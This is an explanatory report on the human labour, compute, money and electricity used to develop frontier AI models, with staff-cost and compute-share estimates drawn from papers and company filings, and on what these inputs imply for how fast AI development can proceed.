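# The human labour and other resources needed to train frontier AI models, and what they imply for the pace of AI development

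## What goes into a frontier model, and why count the labour?

A frontier model is an AI model that is among the most capable, or the most expensive to train, when it is released. The best known are large language models, which read and write text and increasingly operate software for users. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts. The money pays for chips, electricity, data and specialised staff.

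Governments have long counted what goes into research. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has issued rules for doing so since 1963. The OECD's *Main Definitions and Conventions for the Measurement of Research and Experimental Development* (1994) summarises these rules and cautions that figures on inputs help show the scale and direction of research but are not enough until someone relates them to results.

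With AI, that relation is unusually contentious because the product might itself supply the labour needed to make it. A better model can start work on its successor as soon as its training ends, whereas a better chip design still needs a factory. The same count of human effort has therefore been used to argue both for slow progress and for very fast progress.

### How developers make a model

Two reports describe the process step by step: the K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, and Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026). Neither covers a model at the very front of the field. The leading companies publish much less, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists among its evidence gaps, so their methods may differ in detail.

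Developers first try ideas on small models, because the main training stage uses most of the computing time that goes into any one model, and a bad design choice discovered halfway through is expensive. Microsoft AI built what it calls a ladder of eight model sizes, in which the largest uses about 100 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) per step as the smallest. The team trains a candidate design at several sizes and estimates how much computing the old design would need to reach the same score. It tests several sizes because gains in a small model often shrink in a large one.

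One of these tests concerned a layout in which only a few specialised parts of the network work on any given piece of text. The old design matched one variant with 94% of the arithmetic and only 73% of the running time, and Microsoft AI kept the old design. When a change wins, it becomes part of the baseline for testing the next idea.

Meanwhile, other staff collect web pages, books, code and scientific papers for the training data, remove duplicates and harmful material, and decide how much of each kind to use. Developers measure this data in tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, each about three quarters of an English word. Microsoft AI used 30 trillion tokens, all from human sources as far as the team could manage, while the K2 Team had models write about 10 trillion tokens of its training text. Token counts from different developers are only roughly comparable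 because each developer chooses its own vocabulary of tokens. The smallest K2-Horizon model, for example, has a vocabulary about a quarter the size of the others', so it splits the same text into more tokens.

The next stage is pre-training. The network repeatedly receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the right answer more likely, until it has gone through the whole collection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for leading models; Microsoft AI used about 8,000. Many developers then add a shorter stage, called mid-training, on more carefully chosen text. *K2-Horizon* describes a mid-training stage of 1.9 trillion tokens, during which the team increased the length of text its largest model could handle at once from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens.

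A pretrained model has broad knowledge but no settled way of behaving, which post-training gives it. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts and the training procedure rewards the better ones. The reward can come from people's preferences between answers, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback, or from a program that checks the result, for instance by testing code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls post-training highly labour-intensive and only moderately compute-intensive, though machine-written data is reducing the human share.

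For its largest model, the K2 Team used reinforcement learning to train five specialist models in areas such as search and scientific reasoning, then merged them into one within minutes. The team then did a final round of fine-tuning, and all of post-training took 13.3 days. The RLHF Book's *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* reports that developers at the 2026 frontier commonly train specialists separately and then combine them, partly because the work is easy to divide.

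Developers evaluate a model throughout this process. When the K2 Team tested its merged model, it found weaknesses with unfamiliar agent software and did the last round of fine-tuning to address them. Developers also pay people to attack the model and look for unsafe behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming. They continue to update a model after release without repeating its pre-training, so there is no obvious date at which to stop counting hours of labour.

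### The inputs and their units

This report measures staff time in person-years. A person-year is the work one person does in a year, taken here as 2,000 hours. Many people give a project only part of their time, so statisticians add up the parts as full-time equivalents. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015) defines a person's full-time equivalent as the hours they actually spent on research divided by the hours normally worked in the same period. Someone who spends 30% of a full-time job on research counts as 0.3. Someone on a 40% contract who gives 60% of that time to research for half a year counts as 0.12. Nobody may count as more than one, even if they work overtime.

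Deciding whom to count also takes care. The same rules include an accountant who works only for one research team but exclude the company's general accounts department. Two people acting in good faith can therefore reach different totals for the same laboratory, even if they agree about everything to do with AI.

Computing is measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per token for each parameter in use. The largest K2-Horizon model uses about 23.6 billion parameters at a time and was pre-trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, so its pre-training took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

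That figure covers only part of the final training run, which is the computation that produces the released model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) describes research compute as a wider category that also includes experiments at various scales, synthetic data generation, and models that the company trains but never releases. Experiment compute is the share of research compute used to test ideas.

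To turn FLOP into money, Denain and Wu use a simple conversion:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Chip speed is measured in operations per second, and utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. The pre-training estimate uses a chip with a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, a utilisation of 15% to 35%, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip per hour. Pre-training with 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations (FLOP) would therefore cost about $2.5 million to $12 million. Even if the number of operations is known exactly, the cost is uncertain by a factor of nearly five.

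Energy is a small part of the cost of developing a frontier model. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) puts it at 2–6% for four models from the years of GPT-3 and GPT-4, with staff and hardware making up the rest. Energy matters more as a physical limit, since a site without enough power cannot run more chips.

Money is the only unit that covers every input, and the sums have become very large. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to figures in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. But prices differ between countries and change over time, and spending rises whether a company raises pay or hires more people. The OECD therefore asks for person-years as well as spending, and considers neither adequate alone.

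### Effort divided by workers

The argument from labour to pace is one line long. If a model takes E person-years of effort, and L people work on it full time, it takes

T = E / L

years. Suppose a model needs 300 person-years and a company has 100 researchers. The company finishes in three years.

Now suppose someone also counts the failed experiments, software tools and data work that went into the model, and concludes that E was really 3,000. With the same 100 researchers, the next model would be 30 years away. This pessimistic use of the formula depends entirely on E being large.

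An optimist can accept the figure of 3,000 and argue for a larger L. If the company runs AI systems that do the work of 9,900 more researchers, L rises to 10,000 and the time needed falls from 30 years to less than four months. This calculation measures AI labour in worker-equivalents. One worker-equivalent is the amount of AI running time that matches one human worker, under stated assumptions about speed and quality. The two sides can agree on how much work a model takes and still disagree about how much human and AI labour will be available to do it.

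It is easy to push this too far. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports interviews with five AI researchers who considered a scenario in which every employee gains 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human. Taken at face value, that is 900 worker-equivalents per employee. Put it into the formula and the 3,000 person-years take 12 days, which is less time than pre-training a leading model takes on its own. Something other than labour must be setting the pace by then. (The interviewers used the scenario to ask what would slow things down, not to do this sum.)

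More careful forecasts keep the same basic structure. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated how long it would take to get from an AI that codes as well as the best human engineer, only faster and more cheaply, to one far better than any human at every cognitive task. They first estimated how long a fixed number of human researchers would need with no increase in training compute. Their central guesses for three successive steps were 4, 19 and 95 years. They then divided by a speed-up from AI labour that rises from 5 at the start to 2,000 at the end, which reduced the total from more than a century to about one year.

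Both forecasters acknowledge that those inputs are mostly judgement, and the 80% range for the 95-year step runs from 2.4 years to a million years. They have since replaced the model with *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier version did.

### What the formula takes for granted

The result of this division is meaningful only if four assumptions hold, and each assumption is a separate question with its own evidence.

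E is difficult to measure, first because developers do not publish timesheets, and it is not clear what a complete timesheet would include. For example, four of the six K2-Horizon models share one collection of training text and one recipe, so the work on that collection could be counted once, four times, or as a quarter for each model. The people who wrote the web pages in the collection also did some of the work, in a sense, although none of them was trying to build an AI model. Whichever work is counted, E and L have to cover the same kind of labour, because dividing decades of writing by the public by the headcount of a research department gives a number of years that cannot be used as a forecast.

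The formula also treats people and time as interchangeable. Twelve person-months could mean three people for four months, or 360 people for a day. Frederick Brooks criticised this way of thinking about software in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), because cost depends on the number of workers times the number of months, but progress does not. Adding workers shortens a job like reaping wheat, where nobody needs to talk to anybody else, but not one in which each step has to wait for the one before.

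Larger teams also have more coordination to do, because n people form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 pairs for a team of 10 and 4,950 for a team of 100. Brooks was writing about late software projects with a fixed goal, and research that tries many ideas at once may be easier to divide. Model development involves both kinds of work. The K2 Team's five specialists could train in parallel, but only after mid-training had finished.

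A further assumption is that only labour is in short supply. Researchers with ten times as many ideas would still need chips to test them on and time to get the results. Kokotajlo and Lifland do not make this assumption, which is why their speed-ups are much smaller than a headcount would suggest. They suppose that their AI coder would make coding about 100 times faster but research overall only five times faster, because experiments would still take time to run and people would still have to decide what to try next. The optimistic argument depends almost entirely on how much these limits reduce the speed-up.

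Finally, E has to stay the same from one model to the next. It might fall, because the tools, data and test results from one model remain available for its successor, and Microsoft AI describes its development process as a machine for producing further improvements. But it might also rise. Cottier and colleagues found that the hardware and energy cost of the final training run for frontier models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. That figure measures money rather than labour, but it gives little reason to think E is constant. If E triples while L doubles, each new model takes 50% longer than the last, despite the extra labour.

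## How many people does it take, and what share of the cost are they?

Developers do not publish timesheets, but some list the people who worked on a model. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) uses such lists to estimate the staff costs of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra, and OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3. The newest of these models came out in 2023, so the figures are dated, but anyone with a list of names can repeat the method and see which assumptions affect the result most.

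### From a list of names to a staff bill

The calculation multiplies four numbers:

staff cost = contributors × fraction of a full-time job × annual pay × years of development

GPT-3 had 25 contributors, GPT-4 had 284 and Gemini Ultra had 941, based on the paper that introduced each model.

The fraction of a full-time job that each contributor spent on the model is mostly guesswork. Someone on the list may have worked on the model for two years or helped for a week. Cottier and colleagues assumed, with 90% confidence, that a contributor's fraction lay between 5% and 80%. They used a log-normal distribution, in which an estimate is as likely to be four times too high as four times too low. The middle value is therefore 20%, which is four times 5% and a quarter of 80%.

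They estimated pay by combining two public collections of salary data. They assumed a base salary of about $150,000, added 25% to 40% for taxes and benefits, and added equity (company shares) worth $35,000 to $490,000 a year. The total had a median of $330,000 a year and a 90% range of $210,000 to $690,000.

Cottier and colleagues added up the cost of staff, chips and energy over each model's development time, which runs from the first experiments to publication. The chip and energy costs cover experiments as well as the final training run. Staff made up 29% to 49% of the total, depending on the model, or 19% to 33% excluding equity pay.

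Gemini Ultra has the highest staff share of the cost, and its share is considered unusually high. Google makes its own AI chips and gets them for less than its competitors pay for theirs, which keeps its hardware costs low. The contributor list is also very long. Below those with larger roles, it names 428 people as "Contributors", and the estimate assigns each of them a median of about 1% of a full-time job. Together they count as roughly four full-time workers. At the 20% used for the other models, they would have counted as 86.

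### GPT-4 as a worked example

GPT-4 had 284 contributors. At 20% each, that is about 57 full-time workers.

Converting this to person-years requires a development time, which Cottier and colleagues do not give for GPT-4, though they note that its training ended in August 2022, seven months before OpenAI released the model. If the whole project took two years, the total is 57 × 2 = 114 person-years, or about 227,000 hours of work.

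Two years also fits their cost figures. At $330,000 each, 114 person-years cost about $37 million. Hardware for the whole of GPT-4's development cost an estimated $90 million, so staff would account for 29% of the two together, which is right at the bottom of the published range. A one-year project would give only 17%. (A shorter project in which people worked a larger fraction of their time would fit too.)

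The table keeps everything else fixed and changes only the fraction of a full-time job.

| Average fraction of a full-time job | Full-time workers | Person-years over two years | Staff cost | Staff share, with $90 million of hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 28 | $9 million | 9% |
| 20% | 57 | 114 | $37 million | 29% |
| 80% | 227 | 454 | $150 million | 62% |

One guess moves the answer by a factor of 16. By comparison, the 90% range for pay spans a factor of about three.

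Both ends of the table are probably too extreme for a whole team. An average of 80% would mean that nearly everyone on the list worked on little else for two years. If workloads vary independently from person to person, the high and low ones largely cancel out across 284 people, so the team's average should be close to the average of the distribution. That average is about 28%, which is higher than the median because the few people near full time pull it up. GPT-4 would then have taken the equivalent of about 80 full-time workers for two years, or 160 person-years. But if the 5% to 80% range is too high or too low overall, averaging over many people doesn't correct the error.

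The range of 29% to 49% is the spread of central estimates across four models, not a margin of error. The uncertainty about any one model's figure is wider than that range.

The staff share also depends on how one counts the cost of hardware. Cottier and colleagues' preferred method charges each model only for the value its chips lost while the developer was using them, since the chips remained available for other work afterwards. Buying the hardware that trained GPT-4 would have cost about $800 million, and if that full price were counted, the $37 million of staff time would be 4% of the total. Cloud rental prices gave compute costs about twice as high, on average, as the preferred method, which would put GPT-4's staff share at around 17%.

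This estimate has a more basic limit as a guide to pace. It calculates E, the effort needed for a model, by multiplying the size of a team by the time the team took, so dividing E by the size of the same team just returns the original two years. E can help predict how long a team of a different size would take, but only if work on a new model divides up as easily as the formula assumes.

### What company accounts add

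Company accounts record what a company paid, so they avoid guesswork about contributors. But they cover a whole company for a fixed period, and a model's development rarely involves the whole company or coincides with that period.

Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to publish detailed accounts when they sold shares to the public in January 2026. Epoch AI sorted their spending into staff, research compute, compute for serving customers, and everything else. MiniMax spent $314 million in the first nine months of 2025, including $48 million on staff and $142 million on research compute. Z.ai spent $312 million in the first half of 2025, including $72 million on staff and $183 million on research compute. Staff were 15% of spending at MiniMax and 23% at Z.ai.

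These percentages are not directly comparable with the 29% to 49% for individual models, because the companies also pay for things like advertising and serving customers. Staff account for 25% of combined spending on staff and research compute at MiniMax, and 28% at Z.ai.

Epoch AI could not separate staff costs from other costs at Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, because it had only press reports for 2025. These gave a combined figure of $2.9 billion for staff and other costs, out of total spending of $9.7 billion. Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* puts the actual total higher, at $12.65 billion of operating expenses, including $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* reports that the total also includes a $1.5 billion legal settlement. That leaves about $3.8 billion for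 staff and everything else.

The new figures come from the registration statement Anthropic filed with the US securities regulator in October 2026, before a planned share listing. In the first half of 2026 the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. Financial Express gives revenue of $16.29 billion and an operating loss of $693 million for the same six months, so operating costs were about $17.0 billion, and compute and infrastructure made up 53% of that total.

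Anthropic groups its main costs into serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. Its spending on staff therefore has to be inferred from other numbers, which can only set limits on it.

- Stock-based pay alone came to $2.2 billion in the half-year, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. Salaries come on top, so $2.2 billion is a lower limit.
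- Costs other than compute came to about $8.0 billion. Hindustan Times reports that fees to business partners, such as the cloud companies that resell Claude, grew by $2.7 billion, so they were at least that large. This leaves at most $5.3 billion for staff, and some of that must have gone on offices, lawyers and advertising.

Staff were therefore between 13% and 31% of Anthropic's operating costs, as the company booked them.

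Anthropic had 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from about 940 at the end of 2024, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. US visa filings from 2025 list salaries of $300,000 to $690,000 for 14 of its technical staff, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Annual Revenue Reportedly Reaches $4 Billion*. Other staff probably earn less. If the average employee cost $400,000 a year before stock, which is a rough guess, six months' pay for 5,300 people would be $1.1 billion. Total staff cost would then be about $3.3 billion, or 19% of operating costs.

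### Has the staff share fallen?

The accounts do not show that staff have become a minor cost, even though research compute has grown enormously since GPT-4.

Comparing Anthropic with the others requires a figure for its spending on research compute. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of the first-half compute bill went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. The maximum is $6.6 billion, the amount left after subtracting the $2.38 billion for serving customers.

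| | Period | Staff | Research compute | Staff share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cottier and colleagues, four models | 2020–2023 | varies | varies | 29–49% |
| MiniMax | January–September 2025 | $48 million | $142 million | 25% |
| Z.ai | January–June 2025 | $72 million | $183 million | 28% |
| Anthropic | January–June 2026 | $2.2–5.3 billion | $5.9–6.6 billion | 25–47% |

The staff share of costs at the Chinese companies is slightly below the older range, and Anthropic's could be almost anywhere within it. But the comparison is rough, and its flaws bias it in opposite directions. The company figures include every employee, even sales staff, which makes the staff share look larger than it would for a model's developers alone. The older estimates count hardware costs as depreciation, whereas Anthropic mostly rents its computing power. At rental prices, GPT-4's staff share would fall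 to around 17%, and the share at all three companies would look higher than that. The evidence is too weak to support a trend in either direction.

Anthropic's compute per employee has grown. By the estimates in Tom's Hardware, the company's spending on training, research and internal use grew about fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Its headcount grew 5.6-fold over 21 months, or about 2.7-fold a year. If hiring was fairly steady, research compute per employee, measured in dollars, rose by more than 80% in a year.

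Despite this, the staff share need not fall, because employees have become far more expensive. Anthropic's stock-based pay rose nearly eightfold in a year, from $286 million to $2.2 billion, while its compute bill rose less than fourfold. The $2.2 billion covers six months, so it works out to about $830,000 a year for each of 5,300 people. The true average was higher because the company had fewer employees at the time. The highest equity figure Cottier and colleagues used was $490,000.

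Stock-based pay is a poor measure of labour, however, because it rises with the company's valuation even if employees do the same work. Very little of the gain on Anthropic's stock options, for example, reflects extra hours of research. Employees and other holders have options to buy shares at an average of $2.89 each, according to IBTimes UK, and Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives an expected listing price of $70 to $78.

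Accounting rules distort the figures further. Anthropic also pays staff in restricted stock units, which are promises of shares that depend on the company completing its stock market listing. By the end of June it had booked no expense for them. NDTV Profit reports that if Anthropic had listed on 30 June, it would have recorded an expense of $2.9 billion immediately and another $23.7 billion over an average of about two years. Staff will therefore make up a much larger share of reported costs when the company lists, even though the first charge is for work already done.

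Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 shows that total spending is a poor measure of effort. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion in three months. In the amended filing, quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), the company blamed its loss for the quarter mainly on $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, at much higher prices than under long-term contracts, and $2.0 billion for matching donations to charity. Counting the donations as a staff cost would raise the staff share of the quarter's operating expenses by 11 percentage points, even though they involved no additional work.

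Revenue per employee is an even worse measure of research effort. At Anthropic it rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year, according to Mint, because sales grew much faster than the workforce. Revenue depends on prices and demand, and a company can earn more from a model it has already finished, so the rise does not show that a model now takes a fifth as much labour.

Headcount is more useful than any of these sums of money for forecasting the pace of AI development. Anthropic's workforce grew throughout the year to September 2026, so its employees put in fewer than 5,300 person-years in that time. That total includes work on several new models and all of the company's other products, as well as the time of every lawyer and salesperson, so it is a firm upper limit on the labour Anthropic's own staff put into its models that year. The limit is about 46 times the central estimate for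 GPT-4, so the actual figure could be far lower.

### Whom the counts leave out

All these figures include only people whom a developer credits or employs. Many others contribute to a model, and whether to count them depends on what the total is for.

Cottier and colleagues deliberately left out operations staff and data centre employees. Company accounts include a developer's own support staff. But if the developer rents its computers, the wages of the technicians who keep them running are part of the rent, so the accounts record those wages as compute.

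Contractors are harder to track because they do not appear in a headcount, and accounts may record their fees under almost any heading. In the MiniMax breakdown, $86 million of the $314 million falls under "other", which is what remained after Epoch AI subtracted everything it could identify. Some of that money may have paid for outside labour. People paid to write and grade training examples are often contractors too, and Cottier and colleagues left out the cost of acquiring data.

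Earlier research is also missing, because developers get most of it for free. Meta's OPT-175B team, for example, set out to replicate GPT-3, so it started from a published description of a working model, and its total includes none of OpenAI's hours. GPT-3 itself uses the Transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Leaving this work out is reasonable when estimating the effort needed for the next model, since nobody has to invent the Transformer again, but it would badly understate the effort needed to develop a frontier model without prior research.

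The makers of chips and data centres also do a large amount of work that the accounts record as compute. Google's TPU v4 chip gives a rough idea of how much money is involved. Cottier and colleagues estimate that it costs about $2,200 to manufacture, and that another company's chip with the same performance has a market price of about $12,100. Some of the difference is profit, but some pays the engineers who design such chips. So when staff make up 30% of the cost, part of the other 70% also pays for human labour.

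This last omission affects forecasts. An AI system that could do all the research inside a company like Anthropic would replace people in the staff column, but that ability alone would not let it replace the people who build chip factories and data centres. The company would still depend on how fast those people work.

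## How much compute, power and money does development use beyond the final training run?

The best-known cost estimate for an AI model is probably the one for DeepSeek-V3, about $5.6 million. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the model in December 2024. In its technical report, DeepSeek calculated this figure by multiplying the 2.788 million chip-hours of the final training run by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The company warned that the figure left out its earlier research and experiments. Many commentators still treated it as the cost of developing the model, and therefore as evidence that a few million dollars was enough to catch up with the leading US companies.

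The figure is roughly what a company would pay to rent chips for that one run if it already had the data, the code and the finished training recipe, and nothing went wrong. DeepSeek has not published what it spent to reach that point, but figures for three other companies give an idea of the scale.

### The share that goes to final runs

Denain and Wu compared the total that MiniMax, Z.ai and OpenAI each spent on research compute with the estimated cost of the final training runs for their released models. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when they sold shares, and the figure for OpenAI came from press reports.

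| | Research compute | Models counted | Final runs' share | Total ÷ final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion, 2024 | April 2024 – March 2025 | 9.6% | 10.4 |
| MiniMax | $141 million, October 2024 – September 2025 | 2025 | 22.6% | 4.4 |
| Z.ai | $216 million, July 2024 – June 2025 | October 2024 – September 2025 | 12.3% | 8.1 |

If DeepSeek's final runs took a similar share of its research compute, their $5.6 million cost would imply a total of $25 million to $58 million. This is only a rough estimate, because the shares cover everything a company worked on in a year, not one model.

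The periods differ because a company pays for most of a model's development some months before release. Denain and Wu allowed for a delay of one quarter. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute spending grows about threefold a year, so allowing for two quarters instead would match the same models to about 24% less spending and raise the share to 12.6%.

OpenAI's $5 billion is partly an estimate. Epoch AI started with $3 billion for training and a $1 billion charge for research compute, a cost OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which gives $2 billion of research compute in 2024. If it were three years, the total would be $6 billion and the final runs' share 8%. The underlying documents date from September 2024, so they include a forecast for the last quarter.

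Most of the cost of OpenAI's final training runs comes from one model, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that its run used 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives a cost of about $390 million. Even the top of all three ranges gives about $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the company's spending on research compute.

The Chinese companies' totals may be too low. Z.ai's total covers computing services it bought from others but not its own servers. MiniMax's total is $141 million for twelve months, but Epoch AI's breakdown of the company's accounts gives $142 million for just nine of those months. If the totals were higher, the final training runs would make up an even smaller share of them.

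### Converting operations into dollars

For most models, the only starting point is an estimate of training FLOP. Denain and Wu convert this to money with the formula given earlier. Chips achieve a much smaller fraction of their peak speed in reinforcement learning than in pre-training, because they spend much of the time generating text.

How much smaller is unclear. Denain and Wu assume 5% to 20% of peak speed for reinforcement learning in their main text, but 1% to 10% in their appendix. With middle values throughout, 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training costs about $2.6 million. The same number of operations in reinforcement learning costs about $6 million with the main text's range and $19 million with the appendix's. The difference matters more for models that do more of their training with reinforcement learning.

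Denain and Wu estimated the uncertainty by running a simulation with 50,000 random draws. Within each draw, they used the same chip price and utilisation level for all the models, because market conditions affect them together. Errors in these two numbers therefore do not cancel out when a company has many models.

The shares are also shares of spending, not arithmetic. Experiments waste more chip time than final runs, because jobs fail and chips sit idle while researchers look for bugs. If experiments achieved half the utilisation of final runs, a final run that took 10% of the money would do 18% of the arithmetic, which is still a minority.

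### Why an earlier estimate was lower

Cottier and colleagues assumed in 2024 that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, with a median of 2.2. All three companies in the table are above that range.

The evidence came mostly from older projects. The smaller versions of GPT-3 accounted for at least 14% of its compute. For BLOOM, an openly developed language model from 2022, smaller models used about 63%. Meta's OPT-175B team estimated that the whole project cost roughly twice as much as its largest run. By one estimate, Meta's AI infrastructure as a whole was used half as much for experimentation as for training.

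Part of the gap exists because the 2024 estimate covers the work towards one model, while the company figures also include basic research, models that never came out, and early work on later ones. The OPT-175B team also had less to explore because it was replicating GPT-3.

The lower multiple is therefore the better guide to the cost of building another model of a familiar kind, and the higher one to the cost of staying at the frontier. The choice has a large effect on GPT-4. A multiple of 10.4 would raise its hardware cost from $90 million to about $400 million, and the $37 million of staff time in the previous section would be less than a tenth of the total. (A fair comparison would also add the staff who did the wider research.)

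### Can followers skip the experiments?

A company at the frontier has to pay to test many ideas that don't work. A company further back can read about the ideas that worked, hear rumours, or study how a leading model behaves. Even knowing that something is possible helps it decide what to try. It can also train on a leading model's answers (distillation). Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's statement that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose.

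If followers save a lot on experiments, final runs should take a larger share of their research compute. OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in the year, of which final runs cost about $480 million. To support final runs of that size, a follower would need $2.1 billion of research compute if final runs took the same share as at MiniMax, and $3.9 billion if they took the same share as at Z.ai.

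MiniMax's share fits the argument, but it depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2%, about the same as Z.ai's, which is not clearly different from OpenAI's. The 12.2% figure is a lower bound because the total still includes research on Hailuo.

One leader and two followers are too few to separate the effect of being behind from differences in products, size or year. The ratio is also an imperfect test, because a follower that copied a good recipe might need both fewer experiments and a smaller final run, which would leave its ratio unchanged even though it had saved a great deal of money.

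Anthropic's share-listing documents do not separate final training runs from other research, so they cannot provide a figure for a second leading developer. According to Tom's Hardware, the company manages its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads".

### Two prices for the same hardware

Even the cost of a final training run depends on the accounting method. The hardware for GPT-4's final run cost $800 million to buy, but Cottier and colleagues prefer to use an amortised cost, which counts only the value the hardware lost during the run, plus energy. By that method, the run cost $40 million.

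One estimate assumes that AI hardware loses about 28% of its value a year as better chips appear. If a company buys $800 million of hardware and begins a three-month training run a year later, the hardware is worth about $580 million when the run starts and loses roughly $47 million in value during it.

Amortised cost is the right measure for comparing a model's cost with another model's or with the revenue it brings in. The purchase price is a better guide to who can compete, because somebody has to raise the full $800 million before training can start.

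Renting avoids that, but it costs about twice the amortised figure on average, so the fair comparison for DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million is around $80 million for GPT-4, not $40 million. Cottier and colleagues also checked their methods against OPT-175B, whose training logbook implies a cost of about $2 million. Their rental method gave $1.5 million and their amortised method $0.7 million. For companies that rent most of their computing, amortised figures are probably too low.

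### Has anyone spent $1 billion on a single run?

Cottier and colleagues projected that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027, based on GPT-4's cost of $40 million and cost growth of 2.4 times a year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected costs to rise faster, and said in April 2024 that a single run would cost close to $1 billion that year.

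GPT-4.5's cost was close to the slower trend, which projects about $215 million for a model released in early 2025. Epoch AI's inputs imply that GPT-4.5 cost about $390 million at rental prices, or roughly $195 million in amortised terms.

GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI, although OpenAI had previously increased training compute around 100-fold with each whole-numbered generation. A company's final training runs can evidently shrink for a while even as its research spending rises.

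Leading developers do not publish the cost of individual runs, so the evidence for 2026 is indirect. Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on training, research and internal use of Claude in the first half of the year. If final runs took between 10% and 23% of this, they cost $0.6 billion to $1.3 billion, spread over several models. A run with an amortised cost of $1 billion would cost about $2 billion at rental prices, so Anthropic probably did not do one in those six months. Its spending has risen sharply since then, and a run costing $1 billion at rental prices is plausible by the end of 2026. The original projection may prove slightly early, but it was much closer than Amodei's.

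### Power, packaging and memory

Electricity is a small part of the cost, but its supply can be a physical limit. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to run. With so much money tied up in equipment, a developer would pay far more for electricity to switch the chips on a year sooner.

Cottier and colleagues found that the power needed for a frontier training run grew 2.2-fold a year, reaching about 35 megawatts for Gemini Ultra in 2023. On that trend, a run would need one gigawatt in 2028 and nearly nine by the end of 2030. The ten largest US power plants have capacities of three to seven gigawatts each.

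The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, published its latest outlook in November 2026. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* reports that the agency tracked 93 purpose-built AI data centres, whose combined capacity had grown tenfold in two years to 17 gigawatts in September 2026. The data centres should reach about 50 gigawatts when complete. A nine-gigawatt training run would take more than half of their September capacity.

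Connecting data centres to the grid is slow. Planned data centres in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than the local grids can now supply, and the IEA does not expect all of them to go ahead. A large data centre or a renewable power plant takes one to five years to build, but transmission lines can take three to five times as long, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*.

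Some developers are building gas-fired plants on site instead. The IEA's earlier report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that these could supply 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030. But a reliable supply requires 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre uses, and gas turbines are also scarce.

AI chip production also faces shortages of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the chip fast enough to keep it busy, and advanced packaging, the manufacturing step that joins the memory to the processor. In its November outlook, the IEA expects these shortages and those of power equipment to persist in the coming years, and its forecast of data centres' electricity use is lower as a result. In its earlier report, it expected the memory shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. Memory now makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from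 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

These shortages have not stopped growth. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If their computing power is growing at similar rates, they must be taking a larger share of the world's supply. They can keep doing so for some time, because Epoch AI finds that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers. Once they can no longer increase their share, they can grow only as fast as chip production does. Investment in AI infrastructure is already close to $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI thinks that speeding up production much further would take dramatic economic change.

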